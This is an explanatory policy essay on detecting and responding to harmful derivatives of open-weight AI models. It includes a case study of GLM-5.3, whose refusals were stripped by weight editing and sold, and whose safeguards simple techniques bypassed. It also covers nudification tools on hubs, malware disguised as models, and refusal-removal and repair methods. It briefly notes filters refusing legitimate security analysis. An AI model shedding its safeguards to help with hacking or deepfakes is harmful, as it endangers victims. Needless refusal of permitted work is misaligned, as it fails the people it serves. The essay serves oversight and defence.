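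The EU set up the system in 1997, and the European Union Drugs Agency now runs it with the police agency Europol. Much of the information comes from drugs that police and customs officers seize and forensic laboratories analyse. Hospitals and post-mortem examinations provide evidence of harm. When a laboratory in one country identifies a new substance, the agency sends the details to the other countries so that their laboratories can recognise it. If the substance looks dangerous, the agency assesses the risk and the EU can ban it. By the end of 2024 the agency was monitoring more than 1,000 substances, 47 of which had appeared in Europe for the first time that year.

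Police could do something similar with AI models. When they seize a computer in a fraud or child-abuse case, examiners could record the hash of every model file on it and compare it with a shared list. If the hash were new, they could still test the weights to find which family the model belonged to. This would not show how common misuse was, because police seize only some offenders' computers. But investigators would learn when the same derivative kept turning up in different countries, even if no victim named it.

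### Sampling what people upload

Hubs could also test models before anyone reports a harm. Journalists now do some of this work by searching for famous names. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes deepfake pornography tools that remained on the hub after it had removed others in response to earlier investigations. Such searches would probably miss a model of someone who isn't famous, such as a schoolgirl.

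A routine programme would choose models at random, regardless of their names. Lin and colleagues considered it infeasible to test all of the roughly 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in 2024, since installing each one takes at least ten minutes. Installing them all on a single machine would take about 13 years. A random sample of 300 would take about 50 hours to install, plus the time for the tests. If 15 of the 300 answered most harmful requests, the true share would probably be between 3 and 8 per cent. The hub could repeat this every month to follow the trend, which would not depend on press attention.

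A random sample would consist mostly of models that hardly anyone uses, so the hub should also test all the popular ones. In Sokhansanj's study, 20 accounts received 85.8 per cent of the tracked downloads. Together they hosted 4,647 repositories, which twenty machines could install in less than two days.

The tests would need as much care as the test for ranitidine. Testers should use the system prompt and other settings that ordinary users are likely to have, and they would need a reliable way to mark the answers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared five AI models as judges of whether a model had complied, using 300 answers that its author had marked by hand. The best judge agreed with the author in 99.7 per cent of cases, and the worst in only 68.3 per cent. A hub that used the worst judge could report a large change in safety caused entirely by its own marking.

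Testers also find only the harms they look for. The homework model would pass a standard set of questions about weapons and hacking, and those questions would miss most backdoors. The hub could add questions as reports came in. After a report of one child's illness, for example, it could ask every model in the next sample about diet. Even then, the results would show how models respond to the questions but not how often people ask them, and they would leave out private copies.

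## What can be done once a harmful derivative is found?

When a drug is found to be harmful, a regulator can change its label, restrict its supply or withdraw it. Those powers depend on a company that controls the supply. Once a hub's tests or a police laboratory have identified a harmful derivative model, the extent to which similar measures are possible depends on where people run it.

| Regulator's power | Model on a company's servers | Model on a hub | Copy already downloaded |
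|---|---|---|---|
| Change the label | The company can warn every user | The hub can put a warning on the model's page | The owner sees the warning only by going back to the page |
| Restrict supply | The company can refuse some customers | The hub can make people apply for access | No effect |
| Withdraw the product | The company can switch the model off | The hub can delete the file | No effect |

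The homework app is in the first column, even though its model came from a hub. The app company could replace the model overnight for every child using the app, but anyone who had downloaded the old model separately would still have it.

Anyone who has a model file can copy it as often as they like, even after the model is withdrawn. Patients may also have tablets of a withdrawn drug at home, but they finish them or throw them away, and they can't make more.

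### GLM-5.3 from August to November 2026

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 illustrates these limits. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws and wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use it.

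Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills had developed faster than the company expected, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model was slightly better than the best closed models at finding known flaws but worse at exploiting them.

Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as the permissive MIT licence, but KIberblick reports that it is not. Under MIT terms, Z.ai would have no grounds to object to a version without safeguards.

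Three days later, a start-up called Abliteration was selling such a version. It had removed GLM-5.3's refusals by editing the model's weights and offered the result for offensive hacking and security testing, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「說不說」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The company says its model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies were selling dangerous abilities with no oversight. No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

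Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking skills. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the results:

| Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
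| Take full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero on the second test.

Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening its safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

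In early October, Hugging Face removed a refusal-removed version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that similar models were still online. The uploader of the removed model had another refusal-removed GLM-5.3, which the uploader said declined only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Another account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity", which its makers said they had tested by having it write ransomware.

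It isn't clear how much damage any of this has done. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and victims of cyberattacks can rarely tell which model, if any, was used.

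### Why hubs are the obvious place to act

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* identifies hubs and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining points of control once the weights are public. Z.ai, a model developer, co-wrote the framework, and developers benefit from passing responsibility to hubs. The argument is still good, because a hub has the file and the uploader's account, and it controls the page where most people would find the model. A hub can test an upload, label it, make people apply for access, or remove it.

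A hub could also act on many models at once. In the study of refusal-removed models described earlier, 20 accounts received 85.8 per cent of the tracked downloads. If a hub asked only those 20 uploaders to restrict access, most new users would encounter the restrictions.

Restricting a model can still prevent some harm, even though a skilled criminal can remove its refusals at home. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal doing this is different from a website offering the result to everyone. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may give up if the first few searches find nothing.

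Hubs can act quickly when the problem is easy to recognise. On 24 November, an account uploaded a program for stealing passwords and other credentials, disguised as an AI model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But the account had already returned under a new name, with a second upload that triggered no warning.

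Two days later, an independent researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malicious content and found it in five. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded these models 2,428 times before the site disabled them. One copy remained on another site, Ollama.

One person could scan the whole hub for malicious code because it leaves recognisable traces in a file, but a tester has to run a model to find out whether it will help with fraud. A hub could test popular models, a random sample, and new uploads from accounts that have broken its rules before. It could also compare hashes to block exact copies of files it has removed.

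Companies that rent out computers or host models can also restrict access to derivatives of the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, and KIberblick puts the minimum memory needed to run it at 217 GB, far more than an ordinary home computer has. Many people who want to use it will therefore rent computers or pay a service such as Abliteration's. Those companies have customers' payment details and can close accounts. Closing accounts would do little about deepfakes, because small image models run easily at home.

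### Rules that are hard to apply

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed may be able to do all three, even if nobody designed it to. The company didn't tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others online.

If the model's name was the deciding factor, uploaders can easily avoid the rule by choosing a different name. A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade but would catch nearly every model with its refusals removed, including those people use legitimately.

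Some of those uses are important. Hugging Face itself needed an open model after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on the company's site, its staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. They had to give the models large amounts of material from a real attack, which a safety filter can easily mistake for an attempt to carry one out. Boudier advises security teams to have their own open model ready before they need it.

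Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the refusal-removal tool Heretic, says that most demand for such models comes from legitimate research. Weidmann has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has good figures on who uses these models. Another Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), also gives the views of two academics. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how to remove refusals, wants ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

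Restricted access would meet many of these objections, because a security firm can prove who it is and a fraudster would want to avoid doing so. Current restrictions can be very weak, though. The refusal-removed GLM-5.3 that remained online in November required users to accept some conditions, which a criminal can do as easily as anyone else.

Hubs also leave some tools online that their rules clearly forbid. Hugging Face's policy bans sexual content made without the subject's consent, but in June 2026 Transformer found one user there with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of public figures, including members of Congress and a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet. The filenames showed that the tools were add-ons for a model used mainly to make pornography.

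Hugging Face had received warnings about tools for making deepfake porn a year earlier. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of the models after journalists sent it links in July 2025, but did not ban the uploaders. Most of the uploaders still seemed to have accounts in June 2026.

In July 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested nine image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nudes without the testers trying to get around a safeguard, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). These were general editing tools, which a search for famous names would miss. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to filter users' requests, but this could work only when people run a model through the website, because a downloaded copy would not include the filter.

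In a letter dated 30 July, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what it would do about the problem (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Hugging Face's new owner, the chip maker Nvidia, can afford far more testing and moderation than Hugging Face could alone. But Nvidia also sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it gains when more people use those models.

### Whether removal reduces use

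Nobody seems to have measured how much people use a harmful model before and after a hub removes it. The best evidence is on how many models reappear. 404 Media reported that when the image-model hub Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models with the tag "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. If the ban affected roughly that many, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face, which is weaker evidence that removal fails than people often assume. Others probably went to sites that nobody checked, and the most popular models may have been the most likely to return. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that public counts leave out models that people make and share in private groups.

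A better test would track downloads of all known copies of a model for several months before and after its removal, and compare them with downloads of similar models that stayed online. Hubs already have most of the data. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that removal mainly deters casual users. Removal probably works best early, since people save more private copies with each day of delay.

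### Warnings to people who use the model

Many people who run a harmful derivative don't want it to be harmful. The homework company would probably welcome a warning, but somebody has to know that it uses the model. If people had to log in and apply for access, the hub would have a list of accounts to contact. For anonymous downloads, it could only post a notice, which users would see only if they returned to the page.

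The warning would also need to reach people who use models made from the harmful one. A hub could automatically copy it to every model whose record lists the harmful one as its parent, but this would miss models with missing or false records.

A program that runs AI models could check each file's hash against a public list of files with known problems each time it starts, much as antivirus software does. This would work for the homework company, which has no reason to turn the check off, but a fraudster would turn it off or use a different program.

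### Patches for fine-tuned models

A company that receives a warning may be able to repair its model instead of replacing it. Han and Takahashi, who tested public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen, also developed a small add-on to restore lost safety. They compare the official model's internal activity on harmful requests with its activity on harmless ones. The difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and the add-on changes the fine-tune's weights to shift its activity in that direction. Tools such as Heretic use much the same method to remove refusals.

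The researchers need to do this only once for each parent. Anyone can then attach the add-on to a fine-tune of that parent without further training, as long as they know which parent the fine-tune came from. They can remove the add-on if it causes trouble.

The researchers scored each model on safety, resistance to hacking requests, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability. The small Llama fine-tunes had lost an average of 4.2 points across the four scores, and the add-on restored about 2.3 of them. Fine-tuning had lowered their safety score by 4.9 points and the add-on raised it by 8.5, so they ended up scoring higher on safety than the official model. The add-on did little for general ability, which fine-tuning had reduced the most.

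The add-on was less useful for the small Qwen models, which had not lost any safety on average. In those models, safety improvements were more likely to come with unnecessary refusals or weaker general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the add-on would withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it, and anyone who controls the model can detach it.

The add-on might not help the homework app either. It makes a model more likely to refuse requests that look harmful, but a question about how to lose weight looks ordinary. The app needs a different repair that makes the model's answer better.

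Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, collected more than thirty repair methods in one software library. The methods fall into four groups, which differ in what they require:

| Repair | What it requires | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the finished weights | The derivative and one or more reference models | Anyone with the files, such as an app company or a hub |
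| Repeat the fine-tuning with safety constraints | The original training data and hours of computing | Usually only the person who made the derivative |
| Train the model to forget something | Examples of what it should forget and what it should keep | Anyone who can describe the harm precisely |
| Adjust the model's activity as it runs | Control of the running system | The company that operates it |

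Seth and colleagues conclude that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage. For the homework model, that is the uploader, who may be a hobbyist with no budget and may not know that a child is ill. The app company has more reason to act and could use the first or last method without the uploader's help. A hub could also apply a patch and offer the repaired version alongside the original.

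None of these methods guarantees that the harm is gone. Seth and colleagues cite work in which a little further training brought back dangerous behaviour that had supposedly been removed from a model.

### Replacing the parent

If the flaw came from the parent model, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Existing derivatives don't change when the parent does, so each modifier has to fine-tune the new version and test the result again. Some modifiers will have lost interest or deleted their training data. People who want the flaw, such as users of a jailbreak, can keep the old version.

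Even large companies may be slow to remove a model from their products. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that it would take years to remove Chinese open-weight models from American companies' products, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies that use such models. The chairs want to limit Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress how hard removal would be later. But a company would have to do much the same work to remove a dangerous derivative.

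### Laws against particular tools

Criminal law can reach some of the people who would ignore a warning or refuse a patch. It works best against a tool with one obvious purpose. A file for making fake nude images of a named woman has hardly any legitimate use, so lawmakers can ban it without affecting much else.

The law has been slow to cover such tools. Transformer reported in June 2026 that sharing sexual images without the subject's consent was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools. Britain had passed a ban that had not yet taken effect. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove fake sexual images, according to a WIRED report reposted by jitendra.co, but a model file is not an image. The EU and Britain planned to ban "nudify" apps by the end of the year.

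A similar ban would be a poor fit for language models with refusals removed, because the same model can help a criminal write malware and help a hospital investigate it. Lawmakers could instead require companies that sell access to such models, such as Abliteration, to check their customers and report misuse, much as they regulate sellers of dangerous chemicals. These rules wouldn't cover people who run the model privately, but any fraud or hacking they committed with it would still be illegal.

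### Protecting the targets

Stronger defences don't require anyone to find the model first. A software update that closes a security hole stops every attacker who relies on that hole, whatever model they use. A columnist in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing computer systems.

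To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave trusted organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Less than five months after the programme began, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but they still have to fix each flaw and get people to install the update.

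This approach suits cyberattacks better than most other harms because potential victims can update their software. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and schools can teach pupils what to do about a deepfake, but a girl has no similar way to stop a classmate from using her photograph to make one.

### What a developer can learn for next time

A developer that can't recall one model can still make a better decision about the next. Z.ai's staged release is useful evidence because the results are public. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, presents it as an example of how to release a model with dangerous abilities. The release gave Z.ai's partners two weeks to examine the model before criminals could download it. But that is a short time to repair the world's software, and OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using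 the two companies' most capable hacking models.

A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but it would not have made the refusals harder to remove. Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. Z.ai and other developers should assume, when deciding whether to publish their next model, that a version without refusals will be available within days.
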